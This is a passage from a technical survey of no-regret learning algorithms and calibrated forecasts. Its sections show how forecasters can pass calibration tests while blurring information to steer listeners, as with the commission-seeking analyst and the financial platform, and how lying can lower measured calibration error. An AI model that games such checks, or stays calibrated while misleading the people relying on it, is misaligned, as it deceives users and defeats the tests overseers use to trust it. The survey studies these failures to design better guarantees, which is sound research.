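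Optimality in the limit is a minimal requirement, because the agent with a billion bad steps meets it. In the world where the agent can switch buttons freely, a billion wasted steps produce almost the full regret of 0.6 when $\gamma = 0.9999$, but only about 0.0006 when $1-\gamma$ is one in a trillion. To exclude this agent, a theorem has to bound the regret at the value of $\gamma$ that people care about.

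## No-regret learning

*No-regret* algorithms come with an explicit bound on how much less the agent earns than a simple comparator, for any number of rounds and any sequence of payoffs. A theorem about the long-run limit does not bound the damage an agent does before it improves. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, treats no regret as a relaxed form of rationality that algorithms can easily achieve, and uses it to study markets in which programs set prices and place bids.

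### External regret and multiplicative weights

In the basic setting, an agent chooses one of $k$ actions in each of $T$ rounds and then sees what every action would have paid in that round. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and there is no discounting. The agent's *external regret* is

$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_t),$$

where $u_t(a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ in round $t$ and $a_t$ is the action the agent took. The comparator is the best single action in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if its expected average regret $R_T/T$ falls to zero or below on every sequence of payoffs.

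Such an algorithm has to randomise. Hartline shows that an adversary who can predict the agent's choice in each round can give that action a payoff of 0 and all the others a payoff of 1. Over $T$ rounds, the agent's total payoff is then 0, while some fixed action has a total payoff of at least $T/2$.

The best-known no-regret algorithm is *multiplicative weights*. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, point out that researchers in machine learning, optimisation and game theory have discovered it repeatedly. It works with costs instead of payoffs:

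1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an action at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Multiply each action's weight by $1-\eta m$, where $m$ is what the action cost or would have cost in that round, and $\eta$ is a small number called the learning rate.

Suppose $\eta = 0.5$, and left has a loss of 0 and right a loss of 1 in each of the first two rounds. Right's weight falls to 0.5 and then to 0.25, so the probability of choosing left rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and then to 4/5.

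The proof of the bound keeps track of the total weight. Let $L$ be the algorithm's expected total cost and $L^*$ the total cost of the best action. In each round, the total weight shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta$ times the expected cost, which is at most $e^{-\eta \times \text{cost}}$. It therefore ends at no more than $k e^{-\eta L}$. But the best action alone still has a weight of at least $(1-\eta)^{L^*}$, so

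$$(1-\eta)^{L^*} \le k\,e^{-\eta L}.$$

Taking logarithms, with $\eta$ at most 1/2, gives

$$L - L^* \le \eta L^* + \frac{\ln k}{\eta} \le \eta T + \frac{\ln k}{\eta}.$$

A learning rate of $\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$ makes the last two terms equal, and the bound becomes $2\sqrt{T \ln k}$. For three actions and a million rounds, this is about 2,100. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives a slightly better bound, $\sqrt{2T\ln k}$, for a variant called Hedge. For seven actions and a million rounds, that bound is about 2,000. With a hundred times as many rounds, either bound grows tenfold, so the bound on average regret per round shrinks.

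### Two thousand bad rounds

A regret of 2,000 over a million rounds means that the agent earns an average of 0.002 less per round than the best action, for example 0.598 instead of 0.6. That is excellent for choosing advertisements. But a single round can add at most 1 to the regret, so the bound allows 2,000 rounds in which the agent loses the maximum possible amount, and it still holds if one of those rounds is fatal.

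Giving fatal mistakes a larger penalty doesn't solve this. If the designer counts a fatal mistake as a million times worse than an ordinary bad round, payoffs cover a range of 1,000,000 instead of 1, and Hartline's bound grows in proportion. For three actions the bound becomes 2.1 billion, which still allows the same 2,100 fatal mistakes.

An agent can also use up this allowance on purpose. Suppose it runs multiplicative weights but takes the worst action it knows of in every round whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). It does this 1,000 times in the first million rounds, which adds at most 1,000 to its regret. Its regret still grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, though possibly with a larger constant, so it is still a no-regret agent.

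### A comparator in the same trap

The basic setting assumes that an action affects only the payoff in the current round. When actions have later effects, we have to write the payoff as $u_t(a_1, \ldots, a_t)$, and external regret compares the agent's total with

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, a).$$

This is the reward that action $a$ would have earned in each round, given the agent's actual earlier actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that no agent could earn this amount, because the world would have to react to the agent's actual choices while the agent played different ones.

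Suppose an agent presses right in the first round of the two-button world. Left would have given a reward of 0.6, so the agent's regret is 0.6. After that, neither button gives any reward, so the regret never grows. An agent that presses left 500 times and then right also ends with a regret of 0.6, and one that never presses right has a regret of 0. No policy can have a regret above 0.6, so every policy is no-regret in this world and the guarantee is trivial.

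Arora, Dekel and Tewari propose *policy regret*, whose comparator takes the same action from the start and lives with the consequences:

$$P_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a, \ldots, a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1, \ldots, a_t).$$

For the agent that presses right first, policy regret grows by 0.6 in every round:

| Rounds | Agent's total reward | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
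| 1,000 | 0 | 0.6 | 600 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.6 | 600,000 |

An agent can lower its external regret by seeking situations in which every action does badly. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an algorithm that "is merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". It finds an action after which every choice does equally badly, and keeps repeating it.

Policy regret is a better measure, but no algorithm can keep it small in every world, for the same reason that no agent can do well in both the two-button world and its mirror image. For every agent with two actions, there is a world where its external regret is 0 but its expected policy regret is about $T/2$ or more.

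Arora, Dekel and Tewari do get a guarantee if payoffs depend only on the current action and the previous $m$. They take an ordinary no-regret algorithm and make it repeat each chosen action for a block of $\tau$ rounds, where $\tau$ is larger than $m$. After the first $m$ rounds of a block, the world has forgotten everything else, so the action pays what it would have paid if the agent had always taken it. If the original algorithm has regret $R(T)$, the policy regret of the new one is at most

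$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

If $R(T) = \sqrt{T}$ and $m = 1$, a million rounds in blocks of 100 give a bound of 20,100, or about 0.02 per round. The assumption rules out the two-button world, where pressing right for the first time has permanent effects and a regret bound requires something more, such as Kosoy's adviser.

External regret can also count against an agent that behaves well. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that in some worlds any sequence of actions with low external regret has high policy regret, and the reverse. For a simple case, suppose an agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who copies its previous move. The agent's payoffs are:

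| Agent's previous move | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.6 | 1 |
| Defected | 0 | 0.2 |

Always cooperating earns 0.6 per round, the highest sustainable average, so its policy regret is 0. But its external regret grows by 0.4 per round, because defecting would have earned 1 each time if the opponent had kept cooperating. Always defecting earns 0.2 per round and has no external regret, since cooperating after a defection earns nothing. A no-regret agent must therefore defect in nearly every round and earn a third of what it could.

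Arora, Dinitz and colleagues also show that the conflict disappears when both players use *stable* no-regret algorithms, whose choices hardly change if we alter the last few observations. Multiplicative weights is stable, but a strategy that copies the opponent's last move is not. A stable opponent barely reacts to recent moves, so holding its behaviour fixed is roughly correct when we ask what payoff another action would have given.

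### Paying a useless charge in every round

A no-regret agent can behave foolishly even without traps or opponents who retaliate. An action is *strictly dominated* if some other action gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do, so a player who cares only about its own payoff in the round has no reason to take it.

When every player in a repeated game is no-regret, their average play approaches the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. These are joint patterns of play in which no player would gain by switching to a single fixed action while the others carried on as before. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) shows that such a pattern can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions. In its example, two players want to match each other's choices, and each good action has an inferior copy. The players always match, using only the copies, and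 they gain more from matching than they lose by using the copies.

*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp et al., 2026) extends this to *congestion games*, in which players choose resources that may yield lower payoffs when others use them too. It proves that no-regret algorithms can play strictly dominated actions in every round while their average regret vanishes at the fast rate of $1/T$.

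We can picture their two-player example as two drivers and two roads. A road costs each driver on it 1 if they are alone and 2 if they share it. There is also a useless extra with a fixed charge, which can be anything between 0 and 0.5 and which we set to 0.2. Each driver may take either road with or without the extra, so taking it is strictly dominated. Both drivers take it in every round, and they alternate between the roads so that they never meet. The first driver's costs are:

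| What the first driver does | Odd rounds | Even rounds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates and pays the charge | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Always takes the first road, no charge | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Always takes the second road, no charge | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Alternates without the charge | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best fixed action costs 1.5 per round, so the driver's external regret is minus 0.3 per round. The useless extra adds 200,000 to the driver's cost over a million rounds, but external regret doesn't reflect this because the comparator has to stay on one road. The comparator saves 0.2 per round by avoiding the extra, but it meets the other driver half the time, which adds 0.5 per round on average.

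A fixed schedule like this isn't a no-regret algorithm, because it could do badly against a different opponent. Piliouras and colleagues therefore add a check. Each driver follows the schedule as long as the costs match a stored list, and switches permanently to a standard no-regret algorithm at the first mismatch. The drivers never switch when they play each other. A driver playing anyone else builds up only a small, constant amount of regret before switching and about $\sqrt{T}$ afterwards, so each algorithm is no-regret against every opponent.

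Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) explain in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* that the same construction works for any coarse correlated equilibrium. In their example, two bidders each value an item at 1, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. The two always bid the same amount, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 equally often. Each wins half the time and earns 0.271 on average, while the best fixed bid would earn at most 0.27. Neither has any regret, yet the seller gets about 0.46 per item instead of the price near 1 that we would expect from competition.

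### Algorithms that do better than the guarantee

An agent can use an algorithm without a built-in schedule, and common algorithms avoid these outcomes. In the road example, the useless extra adds 0.2 to the cost of taking a road in every round. Under Hedge, the ratio of the weight on a road with the extra to the weight on the same road without it is $e^{-0.2\eta t}$ after $t$ rounds. With $\eta = 0.01$, this ratio is about 0.00005 after 5,000 rounds, so the driver has almost stopped paying the charge.

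Hedge and multiplicative weights are *mean-based*: they rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is well behind another's. A strictly dominated action falls further behind in every round, so a mean-based learner soon almost never chooses it. Kolumbus and Nisan also prove that if two mean-based no-regret learners settle into a stable long-run pattern, neither still uses an action that another action matches or beats against everything the opponent still does. In the auction above, this rules out the shared low bids and brings the price close to 1. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that strictly dominated actions die out among learners who choose only actions they regret not having taken more often. These results are about particular algorithms, so someone who knows only that an agent is no-regret can't rely on them.

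Mean-based learners can give people a reason to lie to their own software. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated two multiplicative-weights bidders, with values of 1 and 0.5, in an auction where the winner pays the loser's bid. In textbook theory, both should bid their true values, for a price of 0.5. The simulated price averaged about 0.27. The lower bidder soon stopped winning, so all its bids earned nothing and its feedback did not favor 0.5 over lower bids. Someone who values the item at 0.4 would lose to the second bidder by reporting that value, but can win at about 0.27 by telling the program that the item is worth 1.

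### Exploitation and swap regret

Hartline reviews proofs that a strategic opponent can deliberately manipulate ordinary no-regret learners into giving it more than its *Stackelberg payoff*. This payoff is the most the opponent could earn by committing to one fixed mix of actions and letting the learner respond as well as possible. In the game below, each cell gives the learner's payoff and then the opponent's.

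| Opponent | Learner picks A | Learner picks B | Learner picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays X | 0.2, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Plays Y | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

The opponent's Stackelberg payoff is 0. The opponent wants to play Y while the learner picks C, but C is a best response only if the opponent plays X at least half the time, and playing X that often cancels its gains from Y.

Now suppose the learner always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. The opponent plays X for 500,000 rounds and then Y for 500,000. In the first half the learner picks A, whose total reaches 100,000, while B falls to −500,000 and C stays at 0. After the switch, A loses 1 per round and drops behind C after 100,000 rounds. B gains 1 per round but catches up with C only at the very end. The learner therefore picks C for 400,000 rounds, and the opponent earns 800,000. Multiplicative weights does almost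 the same, because with the recommended learning rate it puts nearly all its probability on any action that is several thousand ahead.

The learner ends with a total of 0, and no fixed action would have earned more, so its external regret is 0. But in all 400,000 rounds in which it picked C, picking B would have paid 1. *Swap regret* detects this mistake by comparing the agent with every rule that replaces each action with another:

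$$\max_{\phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[u_t(\phi(a_t)) - u_t(a_t)\right],$$

where $\phi$ assigns a replacement to each action. External regret is the special case in which every action has the same replacement. The learner here has a swap regret of 400,000, from replacing C with B. Each driver in the road example has a swap regret of 200,000, from taking the same roads without the useless extra. (Low swap regret also gives a way to make calibrated forecasts.)

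Hartline describes a method by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour that turns any algorithm with vanishing external regret into one with vanishing swap regret. The resulting algorithm can't keep playing strictly dominated actions. If an action is always at least 0.2 worse than some alternative, an algorithm with a swap regret of 2,000 over a million rounds can play it at most 10,000 times.

Low swap regret also protects the learner from manipulation. In the rounds where the learner picked C, the opponent played some mix of X and Y. C must have been close to the best response to that mix, or replacing it would have helped. So the opponent could have earned about as much by committing to the mix from the start. The same reasoning covers A and B, so the opponent can't beat its Stackelberg payoff by more than a vanishing amount per round.

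*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) explains that with one learner and one opponent, the no-regret algorithms that resist manipulation are exactly those with no swap regret. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) adds that these algorithms are also Pareto optimal in the long run, where performance is compared across opponents rather than environments.

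The protection can fail when there are several learners. Collina and colleagues consider sellers in an online marketplace whose owner knows much more than they do. Even if every seller's algorithm has no swap regret, the owner may be able to manipulate the sellers as a group because they can't coordinate their random choices. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that prevent this, but the sellers must compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, in every round. They also prove that if a standard conjecture about the difficulty of computing such equilibria is true, no fast method can give the same protection in all games.

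### What low swap regret still allows

Swap regret, like external regret, keeps the agent's history fixed. In the two-button world, replacing right with left would have gained 0.6 at the first press of right and nothing afterwards, so no policy has a swap regret above 0.6. An agent that always defects against the opponent who copies its last move also has no swap regret, although it earns only a third of what it could.

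Players can have low swap regret and still never settle down. Piliouras and colleagues study a game with six players, each with two actions, who follow the *replicator dynamic*, a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. The players' average swap regret vanishes at a rate of $1/T$, and each player's average behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium. But their moment-to-moment behaviour is chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting point eventually lead to completely different play.

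The game consists of a chaotic three-player system joined to an exact copy of itself, and the theorem applies only if both halves start in the same state. A random starting point would almost never satisfy this. In simulations that broke the symmetry slightly, the players left the chaotic pattern and ended up in different repeating cycles, depending on the exact disturbance. The example also relies on each player having two actions, because the replicator dynamic then has low swap regret whenever it has low external regret, which isn't true in rock-paper-scissors. Even so, the theorem rules out any general proof that players with low swap regret become predictable, which matters if a single round can do lasting harm.

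## Calibrated forecasts

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as its forecasts say they will. For example, it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Unlike a no-regret guarantee, which concerns an agent's choices, calibration concerns the probabilities that people and programs use to make their choices. A calibrated forecaster may know nothing about the weather, or may know a lot and use it against the people who rely on its forecasts, even though researchers often treat calibration as a sign that a forecaster deserves trust.

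### Calibration and accuracy

Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, defines the usual error measure. Suppose a forecaster makes $T$ forecasts, each from a finite list of values $d$. Let $n(d)$ be the number of days with forecast $d$, and $\bar a(d)$ the share of those days on which it rained. The calibration error is

$$K_T = \sum_d \frac{n(d)}{T}\,\bigl|\bar a(d) - d\bigr|.$$

Machine-learning papers usually call this the *expected calibration error*.

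*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) uses an example in which each day's weather repeats the next day with probability 0.8, so half the days are rainy in the long run. A truthful forecaster who knows the pattern announces 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. Another forecaster can blur this information by announcing 60% after two thirds of the rainy days and one third of the dry ones, and 40% otherwise. It then rains on $\tfrac23 \times 0.8 + \tfrac13 \times 0.2 = 60\%$ of the days with a 60% forecast and, by the same calculation, on 40% of the days with a 40% forecast, so the blurred forecasts are calibrated. Announcing 50% every day is calibrated too.

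The *Brier score* separates these forecasters. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. A little algebra splits it into two parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_d \frac{n(d)}{T}\bigl(\bar a(d)-d\bigr)^2 + \sum_d \frac{n(d)}{T}\,\bar a(d)\bigl(1-\bar a(d)\bigr).$$

The first part is a squared version of the calibration error. The second part is small if the forecasts separate the rainy days from the dry ones, but it can be large even if the forecasts are calibrated. The last column of the table shows how often a person who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% makes the right choice.

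| Forecasts | Calibration error | Brier score | Right choice about the umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% after rain, 20% after a dry day | 0 | 0.16 | 80% |
| Blurred to 60% and 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 100% after rain, 0% after a dry day | 0.2 | 0.20 | 80% |

Only the last forecaster fails a calibration test. Yet it has a better Brier score than two calibrated forecasters, and people who rely on it make the same choices as people who hear the truth.

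Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, generalizes the third row by showing that a predictor is calibrated if it ignores all its observations and always reports the overall frequency. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, explains that we can learn from calibrated predictions how many events will occur, but not which ones.

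That difference matters most when one of the events is a trap. Suppose a hundred people each choose between a left button and a right button. Left gives everyone a reward of 0.6 per step. Right gives ninety-nine of them a reward of 1 per step and ends all reward for the other one. A forecaster who knows which person is in danger tells each of them that right has a 1% chance of being a trap. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, but everyone presses right because its expected reward seems to be 0.99 per step, and one person loses all reward because the forecaster didn't say who was in danger.

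### Passing the test without any knowledge

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing, not even the overall frequency, can be calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. According to Hart, several journals rejected their paper because the result "cannot be true", and the paper appeared seven years after the first technical report.

Like a no-regret algorithm, the forecaster has to randomise. Otherwise a hostile "rainmaker" could make every forecast wrong by at least 0.5, by causing rain only when the forecast was below 50%. The theorem assumes that the rainmaker knows all past forecasts but has to choose each day's weather before seeing that day's random draw.

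Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game between the two:

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy. It could work out the chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest of $N$ evenly spaced values. Rounding adds at most $1/(2N)$ to the calibration error.
2. Luck also makes the frequencies differ from the true chances. On average this adds at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{N/T}$, which is no more than $1/(2N)$ once $T \ge N^3$.
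3. So for every strategy of the rainmaker, the forecaster has a reply with an expected error of at most $1/N$. The game is finite, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies: a single randomised strategy achieves the same error against every rainmaker.

A thousand days are therefore enough for an expected error of 10%, and a million days for 1%. The proof shows only that such a strategy exists, but other researchers have constructed explicit ones.

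*A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a tester, Alice, and a self-described expert, Bob. Before seeing any data, Bob gives Alice a theory that assigns a probability to the next outcome after every possible history. Alice wants a test that almost never rejects the true theory. Such a test is *manipulable* if Bob can choose his theory at random in a way that will probably pass, whatever the outcomes turn out to be.

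Calibration tests are manipulable, and so are several stricter versions of them. So is every *prequential* test that rarely rejects a true theory. A prequential test uses only the outcomes and the forecasts Bob's theory made along the way. Many standard statistical tests are prequential.

Olszewski and Sandroni's own test also uses what the theory would have predicted after histories that never happened. It starts with a fixed list of sequences that come arbitrarily close to every possible sequence. Around each, it marks out a neighbourhood of sequences that begin the same way, small enough that Bob's theory gives the neighbourhoods almost no total probability. It rejects the theory if the real sequence is not on the list but is still in at least one neighbourhood however small they are made. The true theory fails with probability 0, but however Bob randomizes his choice of theory, there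 are sequences on which his theory is certain to fail.

This guarantee is rather weak. It means only that an ignorant expert *can* fail, and Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that he is likely to. If Bob can narrow the truth down to any finite list of processes, he can still choose a theory that will probably pass. Olszewski and Sandroni also don't confidently recommend using the test.

Other ways to prevent this manipulation restrict Bob instead. Cheating may require more computation than he can do, or Alice may accept only certain kinds of theory. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs a test that a false expert can't manipulate if the order of the outcomes carries no information, but shows that manipulation is possible when the data are finite. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payment depends on the outcomes, and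 examines whether a forecaster is willing to sign it.

### Passing the test while steering the listener

Jain and Perchet study a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and cares what the listener does. Each day the forecaster announces a probability. The listener, who knows nothing about the process, checks whether the record of forecasts is calibrated. If it is, the listener believes the forecast and takes the best action given that forecast. If it isn't, the forecaster incurs a penalty, which Jain and Perchet assume is large.

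They prove exactly which forecasts are possible in this setting, provided that the process keeps the same statistical pattern over time and its long-run frequencies converge. The forecaster can group days with different true probabilities, as long as it announces the group's average. The resulting distribution of forecasts is a *mean-preserving contraction* of the truthful one: it has the same average and is no more spread out. Every calibrated strategy produces such a contraction, and for every contraction with finitely many values, some calibrated strategy produces it. So in the weather example, no calibrated forecaster can regularly announce 90%.

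A forecaster can stay calibrated and still make its forecasts worthless to the listener by blurring them. Suppose an analyst earns a commission whenever an investor buys an asset. The asset has an 80% chance of rising on half the days and a 20% chance on the others. The investor gains 2 if it rises and loses 3 if it falls, so they break even at a 60% chance and buy whenever the forecast is at least 60%. (We assume, as Jain and Perchet do, that the listener settles ties in the forecaster's favour.) The analyst announces 60% on all the good days and on half the bad ones, and 20% on the remaining days. The analyst is calibrated, because the asset rises on $\tfrac23 \times 0.8 + \tfrac13 \times 0.2 = 60\%$ of the days with a 60% forecast, but the investor gains nothing on average.

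| | Truthful analyst | Steering analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which the investor buys | 50% | 75% |
| Investor's average gain per day | 0.5 | 0 |

The investor would do just as well by never listening to the analyst and never buying.

Economists know this problem as *Bayesian persuasion*. In the standard version, a sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal, and a receiver who knows the rule responds rationally. Jain and Perchet prove that an informed forecaster's highest long-run payoff under the calibration test equals the sender's highest payoff in the matching persuasion problem. Persuasion usually requires the receiver to trust the sender's commitment. Here the receiver can rely on the forecaster's calibrated record instead, so a test meant to keep the forecaster honest also makes the manipulation credible.

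The main application is a financial platform. The market stays in its current state each day with probability 0.95, so truthful forecasts are 95% and 5%. Precise forecasts improve the platform's reputation, but vague ones keep users on the site longer as they look for more information. For some weights on these two benefits, the platform does best by announcing 85% and 15%. When the true chance is 5%, it announces 15% eight times out of nine and 85% the ninth time. Its forecasts are still perfectly calibrated, even though it sometimes tells users that something very unlikely is very likely.

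An uninformed forecaster can also pass the calibration test, but it generally can't steer the listener as well because it has no information to blur. Replacing the test with a learning algorithm doesn't necessarily help the listener. If the listener uses a mean-based learner, such as multiplicative weights, an informed forecaster can get at least as high a payoff as under the test, and sometimes a higher one. In one example, its average payoff rises from 2 to about 2.55 because it swaps the meanings of its two forecasts halfway through and the learner is slow to adjust.

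### What the listener can count on

Calibration does protect the listener through two main guarantees, which Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) call "no surprises" and "no regrets" in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*. The listener's average result matches what the forecasts led them to expect, and no other rule for turning the same forecasts into actions would have done better. The investor expected to break even at 60%, and did. Buying only at higher forecasts, or only at lower ones, would not have helped.

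Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that forecasts are calibrated exactly when nobody who trusts them has any swap regret, whatever decision they face and whatever they value.

Calibration is permissive, but it guarantees that the listener does at least as well in the long run as with the best fixed action, a minimum that Pareto optimality doesn't provide. The guarantee is limited because the comparator, the best fixed action, is given the same forecasts as the listener, so the comparison can't reveal that the forecaster knew more than it said. The steering analyst pushes the investor's long-run payoff down to this minimum.

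Höltgen points out that calibration is useful only across events that we care about equally. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a hundred investments a 10% chance of failing, and ten of them fail. If those ten are the largest, the investor loses far more than the forecasts suggested. To predict total gains correctly, the forecasts have to be calibrated separately for each size of investment. A separate assumption is that the listener's actions don't change later events. Jain and Perchet leave open which forecasts calibration allows when actions do change later events, as in any world with traps.

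### Requirements that exclude more forecasters

A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster the best average score for reporting the true probability. The Brier score is one, which is why the truthful forecaster has the lowest score in the weather table. Hart mentions a related result of his and Foster's, which they call "calibeating". A forecaster can guarantee a Brier score lower than any given rival's by the amount of the rival's calibration error. For the rival who announces 100% and 0%, that error is the first part of the score, 0.04, so the forecaster can guarantee 0.16 against the rival's 0.20.

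We can't judge a forecaster by score alone. A perfect forecaster of fair coin tosses always scores 0.25, the same as the forecaster who ignores yesterday's weather. A scoring rule also encourages honest forecasts only if the forecaster cares about the score. The analyst might accept a worse score in return for more commission.

*Multicalibration* requires forecasts to be calibrated within many overlapping groups of cases as well as overall. If the groups include "days after rain" and "days after a dry day", the constant 50% forecast fails because it rains on 80% of the days in the first group. The 60% and 40% forecasts fail for the same reason. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) describes using such groups to give forecasters a reason to report the true probabilities. The test covers only the groups on the tester's list, so an analyst with information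 the tester doesn't have can still give forecasts that are less precise than that information allows.

*Decision calibration* asks for less than full calibration. When there are many possible outcomes, full calibration takes an impractical amount of data, because the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the forecast. Decision calibration checks only one condition for each action $a$:

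$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf 1\{f \text{ recommends } a\}\,(Y - f)\bigr] = 0,$$

where $f$ is the forecast, $Y$ is the outcome, and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 when the forecast makes $a$ the best action and 0 otherwise. Among the cases in which the forecasts recommend an action, they have to be right on average. Suppose it rains on 90% of the days with a 70% forecast, and on 70% of an equal number of days with a 90% forecast. These forecasts are miscalibrated. But someone who takes an umbrella above 50% takes it on all of these days, and the average forecast of 80% is correct, so for that person they pass.

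In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) consider a cautious decision-maker who assumes the worst world consistent with the forecasts' calibration guarantee. They prove that if the guarantee includes decision calibration, the best rule for that person is to act as though the forecasts were correct. The theorem compares this rule with every other rule based on the forecasts, whereas the earlier result that decision calibration prevents swap regret compares it only with rules that replace one action with another.

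Without decision calibration, a cautious rule can do better than one that treats the forecasts as correct. Kiyani and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict bicycle rentals and house prices, then compared a rule that treats the forecasts as correct with a cautious rule designed for the worst case. For bicycle rentals, the first rule scored 0.474 on ordinary test data and the cautious rule scored 0.463. When the researchers altered the outcomes to hurt the first rule as much as the guarantee allowed, it scored 0.393 and the cautious rule scored 0.412.

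The steering analyst also meets this requirement, since its forecasts are fully calibrated. The theorem correctly implies that trusting the analyst is the investor's best way to use these forecasts, but the investor still earns nothing.

### Measures that punish honesty

On finite data, calibration error can give a forecaster a reason to lie. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes weather that comes in blocks of three days. A fair coin decides whether it rains on the first day, the second is always dry and the third is always rainy. An honest forecaster gives the chances of rain as 50%, 0% and 100%. After 300 days, the number of rainy first days will typically differ from 50 by about 4 through chance alone, and this difference counts as a calibration error.

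A dishonest forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by lying once in every block about a day whose weather it knows. It announces 50% on the first day. If it rains that day, it announces 50% again on the second day, knowing that the day will be dry. If the first day is dry, it tells the truth on the second day and announces 50% on the third, knowing that it will rain. Every block then has two forecasts of 50%, exactly one of which comes before rain.

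A forecaster can also score well by dishonestly giving the same forecast every time. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that, on every calibration measure they knew of, a forecaster never does worse by replacing all its forecasts with their average. Suppose the true probabilities are all different and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster then makes each forecast only once, so the observed frequency for each is either 0 or 1, and the forecaster's error is at least 1/3 however many cases there are. A forecaster who always announces their average, say 50%, has an error that shrinks towards 0 as the number of cases grows.

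Their remedy is easy to compute. It picks a random dividing line between 0 and 1 and sorts the forecasts into those below it and those above. In each group it adds up all the differences between forecast and outcome, and squares the total. The measure is the sum of the two squares divided by $T^2$, averaged over all dividing lines. If the outcomes are independent, its expected value is

$$(\text{the same measure, with true probabilities in place of outcomes}) + \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_t p_t(1-p_t).$$

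Honest forecasts, which report the true chances, have the lowest expected error because they make the first part 0 and the second part doesn't depend on the forecasts. For 100 independent cases, each with a true chance equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the expected error is 0.0016 for honest forecasts and 0.0025 for always forecasting 50%. Both errors shrink towards 0 with more data, as they should for a measure of calibration, so the advantage of honesty shrinks too.

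The known results are weaker when forecasters see each outcome before making the next forecast, as in the setting Haghtalab and colleagues study. Their measure computes calibration error on a random selection of days, so forecasters can't be sure which past errors they need to cancel. Honest forecasting then has an error within a constant factor of the lowest achievable. But a low error on this measure doesn't limit the regret of people who act on the forecasts. Qiao and Zhao prove that no measure can combine three properties: a small error for honest forecasts of a fair coin, a limit on the regret of everyone who acts on the forecasts, and an incentive to be honest. These properties conflict because a tiny change in a forecast can flip a decision. The conflict mostly disappears if the true probabilities contain a little random noise. For that case, Qiao and Zhao construct a measure with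 all three properties, although honesty is only approximately optimal.

Forecasts that occur only once also make it hard to measure how much a listener could lose. In hindsight, one could replace each forecast with the outcome that followed it, so even a perfect forecaster seems to cause large losses. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure can both limit the regret of people who act on the exact forecasts and approach 0 on finite samples from a perfectly calibrated forecaster. They instead have the listener round each forecast to a grid before acting on it, and their measure uses a grid for which the rounding error roughly equals the remaining loss. If the measure equals $\alpha$, the listener's swap regret is at most $4\alpha$. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error in estimating the measure from $T$ cases shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, compared with $1/T^{1/3}$ for the best earlier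 measure with the same protection.

This lets an auditor check calibration and a listener use it. Calibration is no harder to satisfy than before, because the new measure is 0 for every calibrated forecaster, including the one that always announces 50%.

### Confidence and honesty in language models

A language model can state how likely its answer is to be right, and an evaluator can check whether it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Kiyani and colleagues cite studies that found systematic departures from calibration in machine-learning models, including large language models. These departures matter to anyone who relies on the stated confidence, but they aren't evidence of lying. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 90% may be faithfully reporting an overconfident estimate, which further training might correct.

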